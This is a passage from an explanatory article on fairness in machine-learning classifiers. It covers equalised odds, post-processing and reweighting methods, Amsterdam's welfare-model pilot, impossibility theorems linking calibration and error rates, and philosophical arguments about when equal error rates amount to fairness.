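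A classifier trained only for accuracy will predict from A and ignore X, because A is more often right when the two disagree. Everyone in a group then gets the same prediction. Post-processing uses only the prediction and the group, so it cannot distinguish between people in the same group. To satisfy equalised odds, it must give everyone the same prediction or assign predictions at random, and either way half of its predictions are wrong. A classifier that predicted from X alone would also satisfy equalised odds, but would be wrong only 10 per cent of the time.

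This is consistent with Hardt and colleagues' theorem, because the true probability R* depends on X as well as A, so a score close to R* would keep the information needed for the correction. But Woodworth and colleagues show that a score can fail in the same way if the developer restricts the type of model, for example to linear models with very few features. Such restrictions are normal when data are limited.

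Woodworth and colleagues propose training a classifier on half the data, with the condition that its error rates be approximately equal across groups, then post-processing it on the other half to shrink the remaining gap. The condition can only be approximate because samples are finite. If one group has two people with positive labels and another has three, their measured true positive rates can match only at 0 or 1. Woodworth and colleagues also prove that finding the best binary classifier under such a condition is computationally intractable in general, and they offer a weaker condition that is easier to satisfy.

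A more widely used method is the *reductions approach*, which Alekh Agarwal and colleagues set out in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018). It turns the problem into a series of ordinary training runs with different weights on the examples. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026), which extends the method to more than two classes, describes it as an exchange between a learner and an auditor. In each round, the learner trains a classifier on examples whose weights reflect both accuracy and the current penalties for unequal rates. The auditor then raises the penalty on whichever constraint the classifier violates most, which changes the weights for the next round.

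This method also uses lotteries, because its output is a random mixture of classifiers. The developer sets a tolerance for how far each group's rate can be from the overall rate. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of fact sheets on such methods, the gap between two groups can be up to twice the tolerance, because one group can be above the overall rate while another is below it.

*Distribution matching* trains a classifier to give two groups similar distributions of scores among examples with the same label. MinDiff, a technique from Google, does this by adding a penalty to the training loss that grows with the difference between the distributions. If they matched exactly for both labels, the classifier would satisfy equalised odds at every threshold. In practice, the developer chooses how heavily to weight the penalty against accuracy, and some gap usually remains.

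One can also leave the training procedure alone and reweight the data. An older method by Kamiran and Calders gives each example the weight P(A) × P(Y) ÷ P(A, Y), which makes group and label independent in the weighted data. FairBalance, the method of Yu and colleagues, instead weights the data so that every group has as many positive as negative labels. Take the employer from the earlier example, with 100 qualified applicants among 200 blue ones and 40 among 200 green ones:

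| Weight per applicant | Blue, qualified | Blue, unqualified | Green, qualified | Green, unqualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamiran and Calders | 0.70 | 1.30 | 1.75 | 0.81 |
| FairBalance | 2.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 1.25 |

The weighted base rate is 35 per cent in both groups with the first method and 50 per cent with the second. Yu and colleagues prove that, for logistic regression and assuming the groups' data are independent of each other, equal weighted base rates are necessary for equalised odds on the training data. Equal rates are not sufficient, because balancing them at 50 per cent guarantees only that the average odds difference, computed from the predicted probabilities, is zero. The TPR and FPR gaps can still be non-zero and cancel each other out, as with the invented classifier in the previous section.

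Yu and colleagues tested FairBalance on eight data sets. On the COMPAS data, divided into four groups by sex and race, the largest TPR gap fell from 0.23 to 0.07 and accuracy fell from 67 to 66 per cent. On US census income data, the gap fell from 0.19 to 0.08 and accuracy fell from 85 to 81 per cent. Yu and colleagues describe the loss of utility as small "if any", which fits the COMPAS result better than the census result.

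Reweighting can also level down. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested the Kamiran and Calders method on 3,000 simulated data sets modelled on medical prediction. In the worst case, a minority making up a fifth of the population had a disease rate of 13.5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for everyone else. Reweighting narrowed the gap in false negative rates, but about three-quarters of the improvement came from missing more cases in the minority. The minority's false negative rate rose by six percentage points, or about 82 more missed patients per 10,000 members. This happens because the method gives less weight to positive cases in the group where they are more common, as the table above shows. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gap would have judged the method successful.

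### Separate standards and coin flips

The most common objection to separate thresholds is that they hold people to different standards. An applicant with a score of 600 may get a loan if she belongs to one group and not if she belongs to another, although group membership should be irrelevant to whether she deserves it. Weerts and colleagues express the same point in terms of costs. If a score is an accurate probability and correct predictions cost nothing, the best threshold is

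t = cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).

A threshold of 0.82 implies that a false positive is about 4.6 times as bad as a false negative, and a threshold of 0.70 implies about 2.3 times as bad. A lender who uses both weighs the same mistake differently depending on who the borrower is.

Weerts and colleagues reply that a single threshold can also hold people to different standards. Suppose that managers' prejudice lowers the appraisal scores of every woman in a company by about the same amount. Women then have to be better than men to reach the same score, and a lower threshold for women corrects this. Setting that threshold requires knowing how large the bias is, which Hardt and colleagues' method does not estimate. The method selects the thresholds that give the most accurate predictions with equal error rates, and these need not offset the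 bias correctly.

Randomness is also open to objection because people expect reasons for an important decision, and a lottery can treat two identical applicants differently without giving either a reason. A lottery also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. One can reply that the method draws lots only among people whose scores lie between the two thresholds, where the model is unsure anyway, and that some outcomes, such as job performance, are partly a matter of chance.

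Weerts and colleagues find this defence incomplete. A badly calibrated score can wrongly label someone a borderline case, and the method does not limit how far apart the two thresholds are. In an extreme case, everyone in a group could face the lottery. This can also happen with yes-or-no predictions, which do not mark anyone as borderline. Correcting the worked example to meet equalised odds gives every member of group 0, but no one in group 1, some chance of a changed prediction. A lottery seems easier to defend for job interviews than for medical treatment, where the person who loses it may be seriously ill and no one else gains.

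### Eight evaluations of one tool

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested how well post-processing works in practice. It applied ThresholdOptimizer, Fairlearn's version of Hardt and colleagues' method, to up to three types of model in each of eight evaluations, using seven independent data sources. The objection about consistency first came up as a software bug. Identical runs gave different results, which Narla traced to the tool's use of random thresholds without a fixed seed.

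These are the equalised odds differences for one type of model, gradient boosting:

| Evaluation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1.000 | 0.659 |
| Income (US census) | 0.767 | 0.417 |
| Law school | 0.528 | 0.007 |
| Law school, different preparation | 0.518 | 0.016 |
| Student grades | 0.314 | 0.114 |
| Farm loans | 0.073 | 0.177 |
| Health care use | 0.056 | 0.039 |
| Consumer loans | 0.053 | 0.049 |

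Across all the models, the equalised odds constraint narrowed the gap in 12 of the 14 cases that started above 0.2, and widened it in 4 of the 7 that started below 0.1. Narla's headline figures are for the demographic parity constraint, which reduced the demographic parity gap in 9 of 14 cases that started above 0.2 and increased it in 3 of 4 that started below 0.05. Both constraints tended to narrow large gaps but often widened small ones.

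Some of the failures came from the way the study measured gaps. The COMPAS test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and including these groups raised the starting gap from 0.296 to 1.000. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the demographic parity constraint helped in 13 of the 14 high-gap cases. The remaining failure involved a random forest, a type of model that can fit its training data almost perfectly. Thresholds chosen on those same data did not work well for new people, and choosing them on separate data solved the problem.

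Narla also found that, on the consumer loan data, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The demographic parity constraint brought this ratio close to 1, but it did so by raising the share of borrowers predicted to default from under 4 per cent to about 40 per cent in every income band, when only 20 per cent defaulted. Part of this increase arose because the tool was also set to maximise the average of the TPR and the true negative rate, which the original model was not. The study's accuracy losses, which reached 16 percentage points, therefore overstate the effect of the constraint alone.

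### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Narla only simulated what happens after deployment, but Amsterdam corrected a model for bias and then used it on real welfare applicants. The city built the model, called Smart Check, to decide which applications to investigate. The correction did not use post-processing or equalised odds, so the case tests corrections in general more than Hardt and colleagues' method. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model through a public records request and had the city run tests on its confidential data.

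Smart Check used 15 features, none of them explicitly demographic, and the city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The city measured fairness by the *false positive share*, the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. In the original model this was 17.7 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent for Dutch ones. The FPRs were much further apart, at 43.9 and 25.9 per cent, because a smaller part of the non-Dutch group had nothing to investigate. At these base rates, a false positive share of 15 per cent in both groups would still mean FPRs of about 37 and 28 per cent.

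The city then reweighted the training data by nationality. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had warranted investigation and more to those whose applications had not, and did the opposite for Western applicants. In tests, this removed most of the gap. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city wrote that the model treated groups more equally than the existing procedure did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

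In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The bias returned, but in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22 per cent more likely than men, whereas the original model had been biased against men. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the pilot that November, having spent roughly €500,000.

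Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain the reversal. The threshold was probably too low, since more than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people. That would explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why the bias changed direction. Some of the change may be chance, because 1,600 applications leave few false positives in each group. The city's measure, the false positive share, may also have contributed. It equals the FPR multiplied by the share of the group with nothing to investigate, so it changes with the group's base rate even if the model flags blameless people at the same rate as before. Equalised odds does not depend on base rates in this way, but a correction aimed at it can still fail if the blameless applicants differ from those in the training data.

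After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers choose which applications to investigate. The city's own analysis had found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

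## Why do error rates differ between groups even when scores are accurate?

Unequal error rates appeared in the COMPAS data, in the credit-score study and in Amsterdam's welfare model. Prejudice and poor data can cause such gaps, but a score that makes the best possible use of accurate data will usually produce them too. The gaps then arise partly from arithmetic and partly from applying a single threshold to groups whose members differ in risk.

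### Base rates in the arithmetic

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connects a group's FPR to its base rate *p*, its FNR and the classifier's precision, or PPV (positive predictive value). In a group of N people, *p*N have a positive label, and the classifier misses a share FNR of them:

- true positives = *p*N × (1 − FNR)

A share PPV of the positive predictions are right and the rest are wrong, so each true positive comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones:

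- false positives = *p*N × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing by the (1 − *p*)N people with a negative label gives the FPR:

- FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from the definitions of the four rates, so it holds for any classifier on any data. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ.

Suppose the employer's new classifier has a precision of 70 per cent and an FNR of 30 per cent for both the blue and green applicants, whose base rates are 50 and 20 per cent respectively.

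| Per 1,000 applicants | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and accepted | 350 | 140 |
| Unqualified | 500 | 800 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 150 | 60 |
| FPR | 30% | 7.5% |

An unqualified blue applicant is four times as likely to get in as an unqualified green one. This is because the blue group has fewer unqualified people, and it has more false positives in proportion to its larger number of true positives.

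The employer could lower the blue FPR to 7.5 per cent by randomly rejecting three-quarters of the blue applicants it now accepts. Precision would stay at 70 per cent, but the employer would accept only 17.5 per cent of qualified blue applicants, compared with 70 per cent of qualified green ones. A classifier with a TPR of 70 per cent and an FPR of 7.5 per cent in both groups would satisfy equalised odds, but its precision would be 90 per cent for blue applicants and 70 per cent for green ones.

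In the COMPAS data, the FPR of Black defendants was 1.91 times that of white defendants. The equation splits this ratio into factors of 1.63 for the base rates, 1.38 for the TPRs and 0.85 for precision. The factor of 1.63 isn't the full effect of base rates, because a higher base rate often also raises the TPR when everyone faces the same threshold.

### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a theorem about probability scores, before anyone applies a threshold. *Balance for the positive class* means that people with a positive label have the same average score in every group. *Balance for the negative class* requires the same for people with a negative label. Equalised odds for a score is stricter, because it requires the whole distribution of scores for each label to match across groups, not only the average. The theorem shows that a score can satisfy calibration within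 groups and both balance conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

The proof is short. If a hundred people have a calibrated score of 0.6, their scores add up to 60, and 60 of them have a positive label. The same holds at every other score, so a group's average score equals its base rate. Writing *x* for the average score of people with a negative label and *y* for that of people with a positive one, we get:

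- (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*

The balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, the equation becomes *x* + *y* = 1 for the first group and 4*x* + *y* = 1 for the second. Both can hold only if *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction.

If the base rates are equal, both groups have the same equation and the contradiction disappears. Giving everyone the base rate as their score then satisfies all three conditions, although such a score is useless. More informative scores can still fail to satisfy them. Suppose half of each group has a positive label, every green applicant has a score of 0.5, and blue applicants are evenly split between 0.8 and 0.2. The scores can be calibrated in both groups, but the average score among people with a positive label is then 0.5 for green applicants and 0.68 for blue applicants.

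When base rates differ, calibrated scores can still satisfy one of the balance conditions. For example, if people in the positive class have an average score of 0.6 in both groups, the average score in the negative class is 0.4 in a group with a base rate of 0.5 and 0.1 in a group with a base rate of 0.2.

The theorem applies to scores produced by any method, including the judgment of doctors and judges. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a disease that more women than men carry. Unless the estimates of who is a carrier are perfect, they must be systematically too high or too low for at least one sex, give non-carriers of one sex a higher average risk than non-carriers of the other, or do the same for carriers.

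The conclusion changes little if the three conditions hold only approximately. Kleinberg and colleagues allow each condition to fail by a relative error of up to ε and define f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4). Then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or people with a positive label have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups. For an error of 1 per cent, f is about 0.105. A score that averages almost 0.9 among people with a positive label is far better than most risk scores, so in practice the base rates would have to be within about 10 points of each other, and in Broward County they were 12 points apart.

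McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, reaches the same incompatibility by a simpler route. If a classifier satisfies equalised odds, then

- gap in positive predictions = (TPR − FPR) × gap in base rates.

The original blue and green classifier had a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1, so it shrank a 30-point gap in qualifications to a 21-point gap in acceptances (45 against 24 per cent). Calibration would keep the gap at 30 points, because each group's average prediction must equal its base rate. Equal error rates and calibration can both hold here only if TPR − FPR = 1, which again means perfect prediction. McNamara also derives a version for approximately equal rates, which shows that if each group's TPR and FPR can differ from the overall rates by up to a tenth of those rates, the gap in acceptances here must still be between 14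 and 28 points.

McNamara also trained a simple model on ProPublica's data, using age, gender, race and criminal history. On average, it predicted a 55 per cent chance of reoffending for Black defendants and 41 per cent for everyone else. The actual rates were 54 and 40 per cent. Among people who did not reoffend, it predicted an average of 48 per cent for Black defendants and 36 per cent for the others. The model had nothing to do with Northpointe and closely matched both groups' reoffending rates, yet it reproduced the pattern ProPublica had found.

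Many writers call these results the "impossibility theorem" of fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Green and Hu object that a conflict between statistics does not mean fairness is impossible. This is a fair complaint about the name, but the theorem still holds. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend any one of the conditions over the others.

### Equal risks, unequal error rates

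Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, explain how a decision maker can produce different error rates across groups while holding everyone to the same standard. They start from a person's *true risk*, the probability of a positive label given everything the decision maker can observe. If each type of error is equally harmful whoever it affects, the best policy is to apply one threshold to everyone's true risk.

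Suppose every defendant has a true risk of either 0.8 or 0.2, and a court detains everyone above 0.5. Half of the orange defendants have a risk of 0.8, but only a fifth of the purple defendants do.

| Per 1,000 defendants | Orange | Purple |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0.8, detained | 500 | 200 |
| – would reoffend | 400 | 160 |
| – would not | 100 | 40 |
| Risk of 0.2, released | 500 | 800 |
| – would reoffend | 100 | 160 |
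| – would not | 400 | 640 |
| TPR | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 320 (50%) |
| FPR | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 680 (5.9%) |

The court treats defendants of equal risk alike, and its risk estimates are exactly right. Precision is 80 per cent in both groups. But a larger share of the orange group is in the high-risk category, so harmless orange defendants are more likely than harmless purple ones to be placed there.

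Economists call this the problem of *inframarginality*. To find out whether a decision maker holds two groups to different standards, we need to look at people at the margin, for whom a slightly different risk would change the decision. Error rates average over everyone, including people far from the threshold, so they also depend on how many people in each group are at each level of risk.

If the groups are the same size, the court could satisfy equalised odds with the fewest errors by releasing about a third of the orange defendants with a risk of 0.8 and detaining about 8 per cent of the purple defendants with a risk of 0.2. Both groups would then have a TPR of 54 per cent and an FPR of 13.5 per cent. Errors would rise from 400 to about 536 per 2,000 defendants.

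The paper's 2023 revision, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, gives a medical example based on data from about 15,000 American adults. Diabetes affects about 11 per cent of Asian Americans and 9 per cent of white Americans. If doctors screen everyone whose estimated risk is at least 1.5 per cent, the FPR is 79 per cent for Asian Americans and 67 per cent for white Americans. A false positive here leads only to an unnecessary blood test. Separate thresholds could close the gap, but some Asian Americans would then miss a test that their risk justifies, and some white Americans would be tested when their risk is too low to justify it.

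Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues also prove that, for "almost every" set of risk distributions, the best single threshold gives the groups different FPRs. "Almost every" is a technical term that allows for exceptions, but these are coincidences that a tiny change in one group's risks would usually undo. The theorem shows only that the FPRs are not exactly equal, so the gap may be too small to matter.

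### What a gap reveals about the data

One might suspect that a higher FPR means that the decision maker has poorer information about a group. Corbett-Davies and Goel tested this idea with a new model of violent reoffending in Broward County, where police rearrested 21 per cent of Black defendants and 12 per cent of white defendants for violent offences. They measured its accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. This was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white ones. Even so, the FPR was much higher for Black defendants at a threshold of 25 per cent. Equalising it would take thresholds of about 31 per cent for Black defendants and 17 per cent for white ones. (The paper attaches these two figures to the wrong groups, as its own account of who would face the stricter standard makes clear.)

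Corbett-Davies and Goel then deliberately made the scores of Black defendants worse by giving some high-risk and low-risk people the average of their scores. The FPR fell as the scores got worse, and it matched the white rate once the AUC had dropped to 0.57, barely better than chance. They present this as an objection to Hardt and colleagues' argument that equal error rates reward better data. It is a good objection to equalising FPRs alone, but the averaged scores also identify fewer of the people who reoffend, so this method would not normally satisfy equalised odds.

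The FPR can also change when a court treats its existing defendants the same as before. In another of Corbett-Davies and Goel's examples, prosecutors start to charge people, mostly Black people, with minor drug offences, and the courts release these new defendants because they pose little risk of violence. If we add 1,000 orange defendants with a risk of 0.2 to the table above, the court still detains the same 100 harmless people, but the group now has 1,300 harmless people instead of 500. The FPR falls from 20 to 7.7 per cent, although the prosecutors' new policy has arguably made life worse for the group.

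The inframarginality argument has a weakness, because a "true" risk depends on what information has been collected. If the court could not tell high-risk purple defendants from low-risk ones, each would have a risk of 0.32. The court would release them all, and both the TPR and the FPR would be zero. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a bank could exploit this. Suppose Black and white applicants from the same postal district default equally often, but Black applicants tend to live in districts with more defaults. A bank that looked only at the district could refuse nearly all Black applicants, including those whose income and credit history show them to be safe. Its scores would be calibrated and its threshold the same for everyone. Accurate scores and a single threshold therefore do not rule out discrimination, and one also has to ask what information the decision maker ignored.

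### Two stories behind the same numbers

Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations to show the limits of oblivious tests, and both could describe a lender who wants to predict repayment. Half the applicants belong to group +1, where about 88 per cent repay, and half to group −1, where about 12 per cent do.

In the profiling story, the lender sees each applicant's financial record, which depends on whether the person is someone who will repay. Group membership is related to the record only through repayment. In numbers, the record equals +1 for people who will repay and −1 for people who will not, plus random noise from a standard normal distribution. The lender can predict better by also using the group, or a stand-in such as the language an applicant speaks at home. The most accurate score turns out to be

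- R* = record + group.

In the wealth example, group membership affects how wealthy people are, and only wealth directly affects their chance of repaying. The most accurate score is therefore R* = wealth, and the lender doesn't need to know anyone's group.

In both stories, a person with score R* repays with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2R*)). Someone from group +1 with a score of 2 therefore has a 98 per cent chance of repaying, and someone from group −1 with a score of 0 has a 50 per cent chance. In the profiling story, both people could have a financial record of 1, and their scores would differ only because of their groups, whereas in the wealth story one of them is richer.

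Hardt and colleagues choose the distributions so that group, label and score have the same joint distribution in both stories. If the lender approves everyone with a score above 0, the FPR in either story is 50 per cent in group +1 and about 2 per cent in group −1, and the TPRs are about 98 and 50 per cent respectively. Calibration also holds in both stories, so an auditor who checks calibration instead cannot tell them apart either.

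Subtracting the group from R* gives the best score that satisfies equalised odds in both stories. For the profiling lender, this removes the adjustment for group membership and leaves only the financial record. For the other lender, it introduces an adjustment, so the two people with wealth of 2 and 0 both get a score of 1, although one is much more likely to repay.

Even with the features, an auditor still needs to know what they mean and what affects what. If a data set contains the stand-in for group, the record and the wealth figure, and wealth always equals the sum of the other two, both causal explanations fit the data.

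Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, draw the harsher conclusion that equalised odds is misleading. Hardt and colleagues' example supports a weaker conclusion, that error rates do not identify the cause of a violation. The violation is real in both scenarios, and someone affected by it may want to know about it.

### What causal assumptions would add

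A *causal graph* represents such knowledge with arrows from causes to effects. With the right graph, an auditor can ask how someone's score would change if their group changed and certain other things stayed the same. For the profiling lender, changing the group from −1 to +1 while keeping the financial record fixed raises the score by 2. For the other lender, changing the group while keeping wealth fixed has no effect. This difference comes from causal assumptions that the auditor could not have learned from the joint distribution.

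Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues describe several criteria that use causal assumptions. *Counterfactual fairness* requires decisions to stay the same on average if people's group and everything that follows from it were different. *Path-specific fairness* forbids only some routes of influence. A college might accept that race affects admissions through how well schools prepare applicants, but not through test scores that reflect access to coaching. Someone has to decide which routes are acceptable, because that can't be determined from the causal graph.

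It can also be hard to say what changing a person's race would mean. Researchers sometimes avoid this problem by changing only what a decision maker perceives, for example by putting a different name on a job application. This can reveal direct discrimination, but it does not explain why groups differ in wealth or schooling. Strict versions of path-specific fairness can also lead to much worse decisions. In the college example, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues show that, under fairly mild conditions, the only policy these versions allow is to admit every applicant with the same probability.

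Causal assumptions can also improve the label. A court never learns whether a defendant it jailed would have reoffended if released. *Counterfactual equalised odds* compares people by what would have happened if the court had released them, so it requires an estimate of that outcome for everyone the court detained. A single threshold almost always violates this criterion too, so it does not avoid the problem of inframarginality.

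An investigator can best use a causal graph as a list of possible explanations for a gap in error rates. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of disparity. Group membership affects the features in a presentation disparity, how common the label is in a prevalence disparity, and how people assign labels in an annotation disparity. Better features may help with a presentation disparity, but they will not correct labels that annotators assign unfairly. The investigator should also compare calibration and thresholds across groups, and check whether the decision maker ignored useful information about one group.

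Equal error rates need the same scrutiny. Suppose the court in the earlier example still detained everyone with a risk of 0.8 but also detained a random 15 per cent of purple defendants with a risk of 0.2. The FPR would be 20 per cent in both groups, even though the court released every orange defendant with a risk of 0.2.

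## When do equal error rates count as fairness?

Knowing why two groups face different error rates does not tell us whether the difference wrongs anyone. Philosophers and legal scholars have argued about this mainly with bail in mind. Much of their disagreement is about whether a court should treat people alike when they would behave the same way if released, such as all those who would not reoffend, or when the evidence at the time of the decision gives them the same risk.

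### Belief and action

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that ProPublica's and Northpointe's measures serve different purposes, so the two were not really offering rival definitions of fairness. Equal precision helps a judge decide what to believe about a defendant with a given rating. Fairness usually concerns what the judge then does, which also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

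In one of her examples, a mother finds a bat in the house with her baby. A doctor thinks rabies is very unlikely but recommends the injections because the disease is fatal without prompt treatment. In another, a juror is 75 per cent sure that John punched Bill. The juror should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable if Bill sues for damages. The juror's belief is the same in both trials, but convicting an innocent person is a worse mistake than wrongly making someone pay damages.

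Hellman notes that a standard of proof can also be expressed as a ratio of errors. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone did this when he wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be punished. A court that convicted white defendants only when it had no reasonable doubt, but Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not, would plainly be discriminating, and its ratio of errors would differ by race. Hellman therefore proposes *error ratio parity*, which requires the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate to be the same in each group. She illustrates the problem with an invented disease test, given to 100 Greens and 100 Blues.

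| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, positive result | 60 | 16 |
| Healthy, positive result | 20 | 5 |
| Sick, negative result | 6 | 22 |
| Healthy, negative result | 14 | 57 |
| Precision | 75% | 76% |
| FPR | 59% | 8% |
| FNR | 9% | 58% |
| FPR ÷ FNR | 6.5 | 0.14 |

A positive result is about equally reliable for both groups. But a healthy Green is seven times as likely as a healthy Blue to test positive, and the test misses most of the sick Blues.

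Error ratio parity is easier to satisfy than equalised odds. If the FPR and FNR are 10 and 20 per cent in one group and 20 and 40 per cent in another, the ratio is the same, although the second group suffers both kinds of error twice as often.

Hellman also accepts that unequal ratios do not prove unfairness, because a single standard can produce them when base rates differ. She treats them as a reason to investigate the base rates. The records may be inaccurate, or they may accurately reflect an earlier injustice, in which case better records would not solve the problem. For example, Black pupils may leave school early because their schools are worse, and leaving early may predict reoffending. A court that counts early leaving against them uses that injustice to justify a further burden, which she calls *compounding injustice*. A parole board does the same if it keeps a prisoner in jail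 because he suffered abuse as a child.

Belief and action are harder to separate than Hellman's argument suggests, because the right action usually depends on the probability as well as the stakes. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, gives an example in which a COMPAS score of 8 means an 80 per cent chance of rearrest for white defendants and 60 per cent for Black ones. A court that doesn't know this detains everyone who scores 8. Of the people it detains, 40 per cent of the Black defendants would not have been rearrested, compared with 20 per cent of the white ones. The effect is the same as openly setting a lower threshold for Black defendants. So a miscalibrated score can lead directly to unfair treatment, although Hellman may still be right that a calibrated one does not guarantee fair treatment.

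### Would anyone rather be in the other group?

Long thinks equal false positive rates in themselves have nothing to do with fairness. He imagines a lecturer who grades papers from two sections of a course. Each paper deserves either an A or a B, and 80 per cent of the Bs the lecturer gives are correct.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
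| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers that get a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in Section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as he would have been in Section 1. Long replies that Filbert can complain about the mistake but has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, where the same lecturer would have graded the same paper in the same way. Long argues more generally that a higher false positive rate gives the members of a group no reason to prefer belonging to another group. Without such a reason, he argues, they have no complaint about the procedure, and if nobody has a complaint, the procedure is not unfair to the group.

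The political scientists Patty and Penn (2023) start from a similar thought but reach a very different conclusion. Economists call an arrangement *envy-free* if nobody would rather have someone else's share. At the rates ProPublica found, harmless Black defendants who knew their race but not their scores would rather face the white false positive rate of 23 per cent than their own rate of 45 per cent. Patty and Penn show that equal error rates are equivalent to freedom from envy when there are two possible outcomes and people's preferences do not depend on their group. This equivalence does not hold in general when there are more outcomes. If a court can release, tag or jail people, harmless defendants in two groups could face different chances of each outcome and still find their prospects equally good.

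Long imagines Filbert moving to Section 1 with the same paper. The envy test instead holds constant only the fact that he deserves an A, so he would face the same risk as a typical A student in that section.

Long's numbers also do not explain why the lecturer misgrades 10 per cent of the A papers in Section 1 but 40 per cent in Section 2. A lecturer who applied the same standard to similar A papers would tend to misgrade the same share in both sections, so either the difference is chance or the A papers in Section 2 look weaker to this lecturer. The As that the lecturer gives are also less reliable in Section 2, where 6 of 10 are correct, compared with 18 of 20 in Section 1. If the lecturer marks down a dialect that is common in Section 2, Filbert has a good complaint about how the lecturer recognises merit. If the difference is chance, he probably has none, although the false positive rates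 are the same in either case.

Long also tries to explain why equal rates seem fair. Suppose a guide knows that 50 men and 100 women are short enough for a caving trip but has only 120 places. A fair lottery gives each of these people, all known to qualify, the same one-in-five chance of missing out. If the guide has to estimate heights from stride length, the guide must use different cut-offs for men and women to equalise those chances. Long thinks people wrongly apply their intuition about the lottery to cases of uncertainty. One possible reply is Hardt and colleagues' incentive argument, which is about who should bear the burden of that uncertainty.

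### Equal chances for the equally deserving

Defenders of equalised odds often appeal to equality of opportunity. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people with the same talents and the same willingness to use them should have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. In 2018, Hoda Heidari and colleagues turned this idea into a condition on probabilities. Among equally deserving people, the distribution of benefits should not depend on circumstances for which they are not responsible:

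- P(benefit | desert, circumstances) = P(benefit | desert)

If the label represents what people deserve, the group represents their circumstances and the prediction represents the benefit, then equalised odds means that equally deserving people have the same chance of the benefit whatever their circumstances. If we assume instead that everyone is equally deserving, this requirement becomes demographic parity. The choice between the two criteria therefore depends on what people deserve, which is more useful to argue about than the formulas.

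The argument works only if people with the same label are equally deserving, and often they are not. One borrower may default because a factory closed, and another because he never meant to repay. The label also reflects the abilities people have developed, while Rawls wanted everyone to have a fair chance to develop theirs. A university can admit qualified applicants from rich and poor areas at equal rates and still do nothing for people whose schools never taught them enough to qualify.

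The philosopher David Grant defends a revised version of equalised odds. He compares people by whether they qualified for a decision when it was made, not by what happened later. If a court may detain only people whose real chance of reoffending is above 50 per cent, someone with a 20 per cent chance qualifies for release, even if he later reoffends. Grant's criterion requires people who qualify to have the same chance of release in every group. It avoids the problem of inframarginality, because a court that knew everyone's real risk and applied the right threshold would make no errors by this standard in any group.

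Real courts have to rely on evidence, which Grant thinks can lead to a distinct kind of injustice. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes. Living in a poor neighbourhood predicts reoffending, so a poor person who is in fact low-risk will have trouble showing it. Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness", and it can occur even if the court draws the correct conclusion from the evidence it has. His version seems to deserve more sympathy than the usual one, but it is much harder to test because an auditor can count arrests but cannot observe anyone's real risk. ProPublica's figures are therefore at best indirect evidence of a violation.

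Benjamin Eva proposes a competing criterion, *base rate tracking*, under which the average scores of two groups should differ by as much as their base rates do. A calibrated score always satisfies it. Unless the base rates are equal, an imperfect yes-or-no classifier that satisfies equalised odds violates base rate tracking, because its predictions understate the gap between the groups, as McNamara's equation shows. Eva relies on the intuition that it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier.

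Grant denies that fairness requires this. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the counterexample of airports, which scan everyone's bags even though some passengers are more likely to carry a weapon. Many people consider the policy fair because it ignores these differences. The example counts less against Eva's criterion than it seems to, because the criterion applies to predictions rather than decisions. An airport could estimate passengers' risks accurately and still decide to scan everyone.

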